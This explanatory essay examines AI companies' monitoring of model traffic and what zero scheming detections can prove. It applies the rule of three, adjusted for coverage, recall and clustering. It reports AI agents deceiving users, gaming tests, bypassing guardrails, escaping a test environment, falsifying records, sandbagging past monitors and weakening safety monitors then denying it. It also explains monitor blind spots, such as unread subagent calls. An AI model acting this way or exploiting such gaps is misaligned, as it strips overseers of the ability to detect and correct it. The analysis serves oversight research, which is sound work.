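# How much AI activity is inspected, and what zero detections can show about rare misbehavior

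## What is inspected in AI traffic, and what counts as a detection

AI companies inspect part of what their models do in use. Software scans conversations and records of automated work, flags the suspicious ones and passes a small number to human reviewers. Companies cite the results to argue that a model is safe. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in its first Risk Report, from February 2026, that it had not yet seen any incident suggesting that Claude Opus 4.5 or similar models had made a viable attempt at the kinds of harm being assessed.

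If a company reports that it has seen no scheming in millions of interactions, readers need to know what it inspected, how, and what would have counted as a detection. Ten million conversations that nobody read provide no evidence, and ten million skimmed by a weak monitor provide only a little. Readers need these details before they can apply statistics such as the rule of three, which turns zero events in n trials into an upper limit of about 3/n on the event's rate.

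### Scheming, and where it could happen

An AI system is scheming when it pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. A coding agent that wrecks a database by mistake is not scheming, and neither is one that openly refuses an instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of incidents in public sources, uses nearly the same definition, "covert misalignment", and a separate label, "scheming-related", for behaviour that resembles scheming or might lead to it. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for AI agents, uses a stricter definition in its guide for labelling transcripts, which requires both deliberate concealment and a long-term goal of self-protection or gaining power.

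The number of detections depends on how scheming is defined. *Scheming in the wild* counts as scheming a case in which coding agents bypassed guardrails against deleting files to reach their objective, and destroyed important files. Those agents would probably not qualify under the *SchemeArena* guide, because they were trying to finish a task, not to protect themselves or gain power. A company could therefore report "no scheming" under the stricter definition and still have cases on file that count under the looser one.

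Intent is also hard to establish. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI scheming with the search for language in apes, divides the claim that a system is scheming into several: that it has goals diverging from those of humans, that it tends to pursue them on its own, and that it knows they are unwelcome and so uses subterfuge. A record of what a system did may clearly show misconduct but leave room for argument about whether the system knew its goals were unwelcome and used subterfuge as a result.

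The inspected records may come from production traffic, which is everything a deployed model reads and writes in real use, whether the users are customers or the developer's own staff. This includes internal deployment, a company's use of its own model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. Records may also come from evaluation and training traffic, which is what a model does while somebody tests or trains it. For agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, the usual unit of inspection is the trajectory, the full record of one task. It contains the messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls (the commands it issues to other software) and their results.

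### Four kinds of inspection

Abuse classifiers are automated filters on the text that passes between a user and a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes classifiers that run over Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited cyber activity, such as malware development. Other classifiers are meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers the groups that human investigators have observed misusing AI. These classifiers and investigations target misuse by users, so a filter that looks for malware requests won't necessarily react when a model quietly does something other than what an honest user asked for.

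Aggregated usage analysis processes conversations in bulk and shows people only the patterns. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one such tool. A Claude model extracts attributes such as topic and language from each conversation, groups similar conversations, writes a title and summary for each group without the private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for analysts to browse. Anthropic built Clio to learn what people use Claude for, and also uses it to find coordinated abuse that isn't visible in any single conversation. To protect privacy, Clio withholds topics that appear in too few conversations or come from too few users, and Anthropic excludes some accounts, including trusted organisations whose agreements rule out data retention. A threshold that hides one-off topics will also tend to hide one-off misbehaviour.

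Some monitors look for misbehaviour by the AI model itself. A monitor is an AI model or classifier that reads records of another model's activity and flags suspicious ones. It may see only the final output, or also the actions, or also the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared these levels of access on 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. OpenAI attributes this to training, which favours reasoning that helps the model reach a rewarded answer, so the thinking behind an action tends to appear in the text. It also warned that the tests may be unrealistic and that the results may not carry over to misbehaviour in real use.

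For agents inside AI companies, this monitoring is often offline, which means it happens after the act and cannot prevent it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the purpose as catching a misaligned model that exploits its access, for example to sabotage efforts to understand the risks of AI. Some newer systems can prevent misbehavior as well as detect it. After security incidents in its evaluations, Anthropic deployed a classifier that recognises attempts to escape a testing environment and blocks the command before it runs.

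Human reviewers read trajectories that monitors have flagged, judge whether the activity is really concerning and decide how to respond. Employees also notice odd behaviour in their own work. Anthropic staff report it through a thumbs-down button and internal chat channels, and people audit a small subset of internal sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding tool. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes how AI labs monitor internal coding agents and puts the volume of human review on the order of tens of trajectories a week. Employee reports draw on many more people, but they mostly catch behaviour that surprises or annoys somebody, so they may miss a well-hidden act.

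### From an act to a report

If an agent working inside an AI company deliberately weakens a safety test and describes the change as routine, five things have to go right before that act becomes a confirmed report.

A log must record misbehavior accurately for an inspection to detect it, but logs can be incomplete or contain false entries. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later reviewed the agents' transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators estimated about 10% of the agents' activity was missing because computing environments had reset or runs had ended early. Falsified records of tool calls affected roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed.

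Then the monitoring system has to select the record to read. The most capable monitors are expensive to run on everything, so developers often apply cheap ones broadly and reserve the strong ones for activity they consider risky. This sorting can go wrong without anybody noticing. In 2026, METR placed a staff member inside Anthropic for three weeks to attack part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, the exercise showed that the monitoring missed every call an agent made to its subagents, the helper agents it hands work to.

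A monitor has to flag the misbehaviour in the transcripts it reads. Developers measure how reliably it does this by giving it synthetic transcripts, which are constructed records of misbehaviour, and counting how many it flags.

Monitors flag far more transcripts than people can read, so a flagged transcript reaches a person only if later filters keep it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that roughly 100,000 transcripts a week are flagged on the company's most-used internal platform and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. That could be enough if the filters put the real cases among those 50, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the whole pipeline to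 a human reviewer. Charnock and colleagues also cite Anthropic's acknowledgment that it occasionally updates filters without evaluating the effect on recall.

Finally, a person has to recognise the act as misbehavior. At Anthropic, automated monitors correctly flagged some training environments (the tasks on which a model practises), but reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. It is easy to imagine reviewers making the same mistake with trajectories. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of human reviewers comparable to the tests that companies run on monitors.

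Flagging and human review can also happen quickly. In a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, and that Pistillo and colleagues recount, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours.

Three quantities summarise the chain. Coverage is the fraction of a stated body of traffic that a monitor reads, so it takes in logging and selection. Recall is the fraction of real cases that the monitoring process reports, among those it reads, so it takes in the flag, the filters and the human judgment. The probability that one act of misbehavior ends in a confirmed report is their product:

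detection probability = coverage × recall

The figures in this table are invented. The table starts with 1,000 acts of scheming, and each pass rate applies to the acts that got through the previous stage.

| Stage | Pass rate | Acts remaining of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A log holds a true record | 95% | 950 |
| The system selects the record for reading | 80% | 760 |
| The monitor flags it | 75% | 570 |
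| Later filters keep the flag | 60% | 342 |
| A human recognises it | 90% | 308 |

Coverage here is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, recall is 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.405, and the detection probability is about 0.31. Someone who knew only the coverage and the monitor's flag rate would multiply 0.76 by 0.75, get 0.57, and believe the system nearly twice as good as it is. Now let the agents in this company scheme three times in a million trajectories. The chance that none of the three acts produces a report is (1 − 0.308)³, or about 0.33. One time in three, then, the company would truthfully announce that it had seen no scheming in a million trajectories. (This treats the three acts as independent. If all three relied on the same blind spot, the chance of a clean record would be higher.)

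### Coverage of what?

To interpret a coverage figure, readers need to know which activity it is a percentage of. OpenAI reported that less than 0.1% of traffic fell outside its monitoring, but its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. Charnock and colleagues cite this case to show that high coverage within one category of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring requirements to training and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools.

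In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that automated monitoring covered "a large majority" of its internal use of Claude Code. The denominator excluded customers' conversations and work that staff did with other tools. In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had monitored some high-risk evaluations, including in real time, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts afterwards. By then it had expanded offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

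Even "internal traffic" can be defined in different ways. Charnock and colleagues include internal testing in internal AI use, but a company that counts only its staff's everyday work could publish a different percentage for the same monitors. This is a good reason for companies to report the monitored fraction separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI recommends.

Multiplying coverage by recall correctly estimates the share of misbehavior detected only if misbehavior is equally common in monitored and unmonitored traffic. But gaps in coverage are not random. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes near-complete monitoring systems in which the small unmonitored remainder is concentrated in bespoke or local setups. If models misbehave more often in unusual setups, a monitor that covers 99.9% of the traffic covers less than 99.9% of the misbehavior,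 and perhaps much less.

### Monitoring that assumes the model is not hiding

Most of this inspection is non-adversarial, meaning that it looks for ordinary faults or abuse by users and assumes the model is not trying to avoid detection. For example, Anthropic saw in deployment that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to hardcode tests, writing code that passed specific tests without solving the general problem. Anthropic generally found that such problems had already shown up in testing. This kind of fault recurs and does not depend on concealment. Scheming involves concealment by definition, so recall measured on ordinary faults probably overestimates recall for scheming.

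The monitors on internal agents are a partial exception, because companies run them with misaligned models in mind and test the monitors on synthetic attacks. As GovAI stresses, the value of those tests depends on whether the attacks resemble what a misaligned model would do. That is hard to check without real cases to compare them with.

Even in settings it does not monitor, Anthropic would expect to hear from affected users about a significant fraction of highly consequential incidents. That seems right for incidents with a victim who notices, but user reports help much less with a safety experiment that comes out slightly wrong. Anthropic acknowledged that its observations do not on their own rule out models that evade detection very consistently, but it thought this unlikely based on other evidence. In particular, when testers tried to elicit scheming from Claude Opus 4.5, the model was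 poor at doing it subtly.

That argument depends on the model, and models have changed since. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI found its Astra model could, when prompted to, underperform on evaluations in ways that escaped even monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to do so unprompted. But it was reasonable to assume that a model was not hiding anything largely because it lacked the ability.

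## What zero detections can show: the rule of three and its corrections

Doctors had to interpret zero counts long before AI companies published any. Hanley and Lippman-Hand addressed the problem in a 1983 paper, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell one of its examples in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Suppose that a contrast agent used by radiologists causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and that an early report on a new agent describes 167 patients, none of whom reacted. If the new agent were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be about a 78% chance (0.9985¹⁶⁷) of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so the report is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

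### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that any one patient reacts. The chance that a patient doesn't react is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients in a row don't react is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

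p ≈ 3/n

For the 167 patients, the limit is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. Doctors would need 2,000 patients without a reaction before they could say, with 95% confidence, that the new agent was no worse than the old one.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, brought the rule of three to surgeons. Keyhole surgery was spreading quickly, and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. Eypasch et al. collected published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limits on the rate of that injury ranged from 0.4% to 12%, which by the rule of three correspond to series of roughly 750 and 25 operations. They concluded that it was premature or even irresponsible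 to call keyhole surgery the method of choice on the basis of a single study. They recommend the rule for samples larger than 30, although at 20 it gives 15%, close to the 14% from the exact formula.

Lowering the upper limit on an event's rate tenfold takes about ten times as many clean trials. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 3 in the formula corresponds to 95% confidence. It becomes 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. *SignalCount* (2026) uses 2.3 in a system for estimating how many records in a large collection match a description.

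The 95% confidence level has no deep justification. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) instead derives the required strength of evidence from how bad each kind of error would be. A regulator who considers an unsafe deployment 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs at least 915 trials with no detections if the harm would occur once in 100 trials, and 92,097 if it would occur once in 10,000.

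The 3/n figure is the highest rate reasonably consistent with a run of zero detections. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. Winkler and colleagues show the harm in treating the limit as an estimate, using a case from one of their own families. A screening programme for metabolic disorders had produced about 13,000 correct negative results when Smith's newborn daughter became the first to test positive. By the rule of three, the test's false-positive rate was at most 3/13,000. Using that limit as the actual rate gives a 1.8% chance that the baby had the disorder, while using their own best estimate of the rate gives 5.3%. An AI company could likewise underestimate the chance that a rare alert is genuine if it treats the upper limit of its monitor's false-alarm rate as the actual rate.

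A clean run also does not prove that the rate is zero. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 1 in 200 has about a 0.67% chance of not appearing in 1,000 trials. Such a result is unusual, but anyone who reads many clean reports will come across some.

Timing a report to come just before something goes wrong does little to undermine the rule of three. *Another rule of three, this one in statistics*, from Decision Science News, simulates an inspector who tests products off a production line until the first defect appears, then computes 3/n from the n clean products before it. Over 10,000 repetitions at each of three defect rates, the interval from zero to 3/n contained the true rate about 95% of the time, even though the inspector always stopped at the point that made the defect rate look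 lowest. When the inspector stopped halfway to the first defect, the figure rose above 99.7%. The rule does fail if a company restarts the count after every incident and publishes only its longest clean run.

### Correcting for coverage and recall

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, that the rate is the same in every trial, and that whoever examines a trial is certain to notice the event. AI companies can't rely on the last assumption, though surgeons usually can, because a severed artery is hard to overlook.

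Suppose a company runs N trajectories with coverage c and recall s. If each trajectory contains scheming with probability p, it leads to a confirmed report with probability p × c × s. Putting this in place of p in the derivation gives

p ≈ 3/(N × c × s)

The product N × c × s gives the equivalent number of perfectly inspected trajectories. Twenty million trajectories with full coverage and 50% recall are equivalent to ten million perfectly inspected ones, so with zero detections the upper limit is 3 in 10 million. Ignoring recall would give a limit half as large. If coverage were 5% instead, the twenty million trajectories would be equivalent to only 500,000 perfectly inspected ones, and the limit would rise to 6 in a million.

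Whether a rate of 3 in 10 million is negligible depends on the volume of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates the expected number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. By that calculation, a company that runs another 100 million trajectories under the same conditions could expect up to 30 acts of scheming, even with a clean record so far.

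Veterinary scientists have used the same correction for years, because they often need to show that a herd or region is free of a disease and their tests miss some infected animals. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* replaces the infection rate p with p times the test's sensitivity (the veterinary name for recall) and adds a term for false positives. The AI version can omit that term if people check each flag before counting it as a detection.

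*Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* describes how investigators in Timor-Leste planned a survey to establish whether Atauro Island, with about 5,000 pigs, was free of African swine fever. Their test had a sensitivity of 98%, and they calculated that 29 random samples, all negative, would rule out an infection rate of 10% or more at 95% confidence. If the test had detected only half of infected pigs, they would have needed 59 samples. Because the survey was designed to rule out only rates of 10% or more, hundreds of pigs could have been infected even if all 29 samples were negative.

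Absolute proof of absence is out of reach. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* points out that it would require testing every individual with a perfect test. An AI company can come close to testing everything, because software can read every log, but it cannot make the test perfect.

Recall is also the least certain number in the formula, because it comes from tests on synthetic transcripts. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns against using the worst plausible value for every input, because the result is more pessimistic than its 5% label implies. It seems better to publish the limit for several values of recall, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the company's guess. For 20 million fully covered trajectories, the limit is about 1.9 in 10 million at 80% recall, 3 in 10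 million at 50%, and 15 in 10 million at 10%.

### The rate, and the number of acts already in the log

People often confuse two questions about a clean record. The first is how often the model schemes, which helps predict what it will do next month. The second is how many acts of scheming have already gone unnoticed.

Even if a company reads every trajectory and misses nothing, zero detections show only that the log contains no scheming. The model's underlying rate of scheming could still be as high as 3/N, because a model that schemes very rarely may not have done so yet.

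For the number of past acts, suppose that the log contains k of them, each with an independent detection probability d. All k escape with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. Setting this to 5% and solving for k gives

k = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − d)

Any larger number of acts would probably have produced at least one report. This formula doesn't depend on the number of trajectories, N. If monitors read 5% of the traffic, a clean record is consistent with up to 58 acts, whether the company ran a hundred thousand trajectories or a hundred million.

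The table gives the largest number of acts that zero detections leave open at 95% confidence.

| Coverage | Acts possible with perfect recall | Acts possible with 50% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 25% | 10 | 22 |
| 5% | 58 | 118 |
| 0.2% | about 1,500 | about 3,000 |
| 0.02% | about 15,000 | about 30,000 |

These levels of coverage are realistic. A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists all five among the sampling rates for different kinds of Anthropic's internal traffic. At low coverage, halving the recall doubles the number of acts that may have escaped detection. I think the change in the top row is more important for how people read claims of complete monitoring, because with 50% recall, a company that reads everything can no longer say that nothing happened.

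Zero detections at 0.02% coverage cannot rule out 15,000 hidden acts, though this doesn't make that many likely. More traffic lowers the possible rate, since 15,000 acts would be 1.5% of a million trajectories but only 0.00015% of ten billion. It does not reduce the possible number of past acts, which matters more than the rate if a single act could do lasting damage, for example by corrupting a safety experiment on which later decisions depend.

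The formula treats each act as having its own separate chance of selection, so it slightly overstates the chance of missing all the misbehavior when a company draws a fixed number of records from a finite log. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade"* gives the exact calculation for shipments of animals, with an example of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If an inspector tests 50 of them with a perfect test, the exact chance of missing all three infected animals is 12.1%, and the simpler formula gives 12.5%.

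### Repeated acts and shared blind spots

The same reasoning shows how quickly a persistent schemer would be caught. If a model commits k acts and detections are independent, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If monitoring has a 5% chance of detecting each act of misbehavior, it will detect at least one of ten acts about 40% of the time, and at least one of 58 acts about 95% of the time. Sparse monitoring can therefore work quite well against misbehavior that must be repeated many times to succeed, but it offers little protection when a single act is enough.

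Independence is a reasonable assumption when acts escape because of random sampling, but much less reasonable when the monitor reads them and fails to recognise them. Suppose one company reads a random 5% of trajectories with perfect recall, and another reads all of them with 5% recall. Both have a detection probability of 5%. At the first company, each new act has a fresh 5% chance of being read, whereas a monitor at the second that misses one kind of act will probably miss that kind again.

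*R-BED* gives bounds for cases like this, where nobody knows how strongly two failures depend on each other. It applies them to safety controls, but they hold for any two events. If each of two acts has a 50% chance of escaping detection, the chance that both escape is 25% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 0% to 50% if they are not. When the acts share a blind spot completely, the chance that all of them escape stays at 50%, even if the log contains a thousand. In that case, the table's limit of four acts, for full coverage and 50% recall, no longer holds.

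An average recall figure can hide a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor never catches. Suppose a monitor catches every attempt to delete files without permission but no attempt to weaken a safety test. If a company measures recall on synthetic transcripts with equal numbers of each, the result is 50%. If the monitor then flags nothing in 20 million trajectories, the upper limit on the rate of unauthorised deletion attempts is 1.5 in 10 million, but there is no such limit for attempts to weaken tests. This is a strong reason to report recall separately for each kind of misbehaviour. *SignalCount* attaches a similar condition to its own zero-event limit, which covers the true count only if every real match scores above the system's threshold.

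### Clustering

Interactions also resemble one another when they share a prompt, an account or a model version. We learn much less from ten thousand trajectories in which one customer requests the same report every morning than from ten thousand from different customers.

Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, explains the usual correction, which divides the sample size by a "design effect":

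D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of observations in each cluster and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. It runs from 0, when they are no more alike than members of different clusters, to 1, when they are identical. In Stevenson's example, surveyors want to know how many households still use the stoves an aid project donated. Each village has about 75 households and ρ is 0.20, so D is 1 + 74 × 0.20 = 15.8. The surveyors have to visit 96 villages, or 7,200 households, to learn as much as they would from about 456 independent households.

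Suppose the 20 million AI trajectories come from accounts with 1,000 trajectories each, and ρ is just 0.01. Then D is about 11, the effective sample falls to about 1.8 million, and the upper limit at 50% recall rises from 3 in 10 million to about 33 in 10 million. These inputs are invented, and the formula is only a rough guide for very rare events, but the example shows that a correlation too small to notice can weaken the evidence tenfold when clusters are large. The company also cannot estimate ρ from its own data, because that requires some detected cases and it has none.

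The rule of three can give far too low a limit when a test repeats a few prompts many times. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* drew 9,000 responses per model from 90 prompts in its stress tests to measure how consistently each model behaves. If a test of that design found no failures, the rule of three applied to 9,000 responses would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the failure rate. But if the prompt alone determined whether the model failed, the effective sample size would be 90, and the limit would be 3.3%.

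Model versions form the largest clusters. Every trajectory from one version comes from the same training, so if that training produced a hidden goal, every trajectory shares it. Twenty million clean trajectories are evidence about how often that version schemes, but much weaker evidence about whether the next version will. For that question the unit is the model version, so a company with four clean versions has a sample of four. The exact formula then gives an upper limit of 53% on the chance that a new version schemes, which rules out little. Companies do have other evidence about new models, but it doesn't come from counting old trajectories.

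### Changing conditions

The rule also assumes a constant rate, and *R-BED* adds that the trials must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. Neither assumption is safe for AI agents, because companies release new versions, connect them to new tools and give them longer tasks with more access. If a model has never had the chance to interfere with its own monitoring, its clean record doesn't show what it would do when the chance arises.

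Coverage also changes over time, as it did at Anthropic in 2026. If a company's coverage has grown, applying today's figure to last year's traffic makes the limit too low. For example, a company might run 10 million trajectories at 5% coverage and then 10 million at 80%, with 50% recall throughout. The two periods count as 250,000 and 4 million perfectly inspected trajectories, so the combined limit is 3 divided by 4.25 million, or about 7 in 10 million. Using 80% for both periods would give about 4 in 10 million.

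Even the correct figure holds only if the model behaved the same way in both periods. If an early version might have been worse, the company has to judge that version on the first period alone, where the limit is 12 in a million, because the later traffic, though better monitored, doesn't show how the earlier version behaved.

### Calls and trajectories

Finally, the result depends on the unit the company samples. The blog post *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* illustrates this by explaining the rule through proofreading. If a proofreader finds no errors in 200 pages, the chance of an error on a page is probably below 1.5%. If the proofreader finds none in 200 sentences, the chance of an error in a sentence is probably below 1.5%, which is a much weaker result for the book.

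AI agents work through many calls, each of which is one request to the model or one command to a tool. If a monitor samples 0.2% of calls at random, the chance that it reads at least one call from a 100-call task is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

A company could truthfully say that it samples 0.2% of its calls, or that its monitor touches 18% of its long tasks, but the probability of detecting misbehaviour also depends on how much of the task reveals it. If every one of a task's 100 calls would reveal it, the detection probability is 18% with perfect recall, and zero detections are consistent with up to about 15 acts. If only one call would, the probability is 0.2% and the limit rises to about 1,500 acts. Most real cases probably fall between these. A monitor that reads the prompt along with the response also covers any history the prompt contains, so a later call may expose an earlier act.

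The choice of unit also affects the rate. Twenty million tasks of 100 calls each make 2 billion calls, and a 0.2% sample contains 4 million of them. With no detections and perfect recall, the upper limit is 7.5 in 10 million per call. If only one call in a task would reveal the act, the limit per task is a hundred times higher, at 7.5 in 100,000.

For scheming, the trajectory is usually a better unit than the single call, because a call may look innocent until a reader knows what the agent was asked to do. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) also uses whole sessions as the unit, for the related problem of estimating the chance of meeting a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Its experiment draws 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 coding sessions and repeats the draw 1,000 times. Because the full collection is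 known, the calculated limit can be checked in every run against the true share of sessions with still-unseen failures. No company can make that check for scheming in its own traffic, because it would first need to know about every case.

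## OpenAI's internal coding agents: near-complete coverage and no top-severity alert

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The system read 99.9% of their traffic and raised no alert at its highest severity level in about five months. With coverage that high, the strength of this result as evidence against scheming depends almost entirely on how well the monitor recognises scheming.

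OpenAI had good reason to start with these agents. In *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*, Shapiro (2026) explains that the agents can access some of the company's internal systems and read the documentation and code of their own safeguards. In theory, they could also influence how OpenAI trains or constrains later models.

### How the system worked

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time, running at its highest reasoning effort. It read the whole trajectory and checked whether the agent had done what the user intended and whether any action had broken OpenAI's security or compliance rules.

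Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, the system categorized it and gave it a severity level. People on OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams investigated the more serious cases. The monitoring was offline, although OpenAI planned to add real-time blocking.

The system reviewed tens of millions of trajectories in those five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from OpenAI's deliberate internal testing. No conversation triggered the highest-level alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare, high-stakes misalignment such as coherent scheming.

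If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the moderate alerts amount to one trajectory in 20,000, or roughly 46 a week. For nearly all the rest, the monitor's rating was final unless an employee complained. The count of zero top-severity alerts therefore mostly reflects how the monitor rated what it saw. If it detected an act of scheming but rated it as a minor fault, a person would probably never have reviewed it.

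### What it found

Shapiro relays OpenAI's classification of the misbehavior by how often it appeared.

| Frequency | Kinds of misbehavior |
|---|---|
| Common (each under 1% of traffic) | Working around restrictions; telling the user something false about what the agent did; hiding doubts that appear in the agent's reasoning |
| Uncommon | Asking for confirmations the agent doesn't need; gaming a test instead of solving the problem |
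| Rare but high severity | Trying to send data to unapproved outside services; destructive actions such as deleting stored data |
| Very rare (a handful of cases each) | Obeying instructions planted in retrieved material; trying to manipulate a monitor or grader |
| Seen only in constructed tests | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sabotage and scheming |

Agents deceived users fairly often, and some took destructive actions. OpenAI still recorded no scheming, mainly because it found no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. It concluded that its models were too eager to get around restrictions in pursuit of the user's goal.

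One reader objected that this wording made the agents sound as if they only wanted to complete the task, which did not fit the examples of misconduct. The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system agreed that the wording could have been better, and said the core point was that the agents' goals seemed myopic, meaning that the agents did not appear to care about what happened long after the task was over. This claim is narrower than "no hidden goals". A definition of scheming that included short-lived hidden goals might well cover some of the deception in the top row of the table.

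A model's motive can also be unclear even when the whole transcript is available. In one case, a user's automated loop kept asking a model for the time. The model worked out that it was probably talking to a machine, and after enough repetitions it began sending back instructions, some of them destructive. OpenAI attributed this to confusion. Some readers thought the model was trying to make the prompts stop, which would make the act deliberate, but not a long-term plot.

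The bar for the top severity level seems to have stayed high. In October 2026, two of OpenAI's internal coding agents weakened parts of the company's monitoring during routine work, and one falsely denied it. Neither case ranked among the most critical, according to The News International's *OpenAI admits AI agents weakened internal safety monitors and falsely denied it*. The absence of top-severity alerts therefore does not show that nothing alarming happened.

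The milder findings helped OpenAI discover that one of its own developer prompts had inadvertently encouraged agents to work around restrictions. After OpenAI revised the prompt, the behavior became less frequent but did not disappear.

### What the zero leaves open

The formulas for a clean record depend on recall, which is unknown here. The table below shows the results for four possible values of recall, using 20 million reviewed trajectories and 99.9% coverage. Both limits are at 95% confidence.

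| Recall for scheming | Upper limit on the rate of scheming | Acts that could have escaped detection |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.7 in 10 million trajectories | 1 |
| 50% | 3 in 10 million | 4 |
| 10% | 15 in 10 million | 28 |
| 1% | 150 in 10 million | 298 |

If OpenAI had actually reviewed 80 million trajectories, the rates in the middle column would be a quarter as high, and the numbers in the right-hand column would stay the same.

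OpenAI's coverage is already so close to complete that closing the last 0.1% gap would leave every number in the right-hand column unchanged. Raising recall from 10% to 50% would cut the number of possible undetected acts from 28 to 4. An extra month of engineering would therefore be far more useful if spent finding out what the monitor misses than connecting the last few machines to it.

The unread 0.1% of 20 million trajectories would be about 20,000, mostly from unusual setups where misbehavior may be more common. Coverage was 99.9% in March and may have been lower in earlier months. But even if it averaged only 80% over the five months, the limit at 50% recall would rise from four acts to five, while uncertainty about recall changes the limit by hundreds of acts.

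Neither column puts any limit on a kind of scheming that the monitor never recognises.

### Does agreement with employees show high recall?

OpenAI's main evidence for recall on real traffic is that its monitor flagged every interaction that employees had independently reported. The monitor also found cases that would probably have gone unnoticed otherwise.

How much this proves depends partly on the number of reports. If employees had reported ten cases and the monitor had caught them all, we could be 95% confident that it catches at least 74% of cases of that kind. With 30 reports, all caught, the figure would be 90%.

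The larger difficulty is the phrase "cases of that kind". Employees mostly report conspicuous behavior, and the monitor probably finds those cases easy too.

An invented example shows how misleading the comparison could be. Suppose agents commit 1,000 acts of misbehavior, 100 obvious and 900 subtle. Employees report 50 of the obvious acts and none of the subtle ones. The monitor catches all 100 obvious acts but only 90 of the subtle ones, so its recall is 19%. It would still look excellent on the evidence OpenAI offers, because it flagged everything the employees reported plus 140 acts that they didn't.

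The comparison can't distinguish a monitor with 19% recall from one with 95%, though nothing suggests that the monitor's actual recall is 19%. It is even less informative about scheming, since a scheming model would try to keep employees from noticing what it was doing.

OpenAI acknowledges most of these limits. Shapiro reports OpenAI as saying that the monitor's match with employees' reports doesn't rule out subtler misalignment, and that it cannot yet confidently quantify how much the monitor misses in real traffic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect. The monitor scored perfectly on a constructed test in which an agent tried to covertly sabotage code, but OpenAI called the test unrealistically straightforward in many ways.

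Another reader asked how OpenAI had checked the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise one, and that the monitors should catch it planning, because current models' reasoning was easy to monitor and seemed hard for the models to control. This was a fair argument about the models of March 2026, but it has since become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor did and is less likely to put incriminating information there.

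### Would a model report its own kind?

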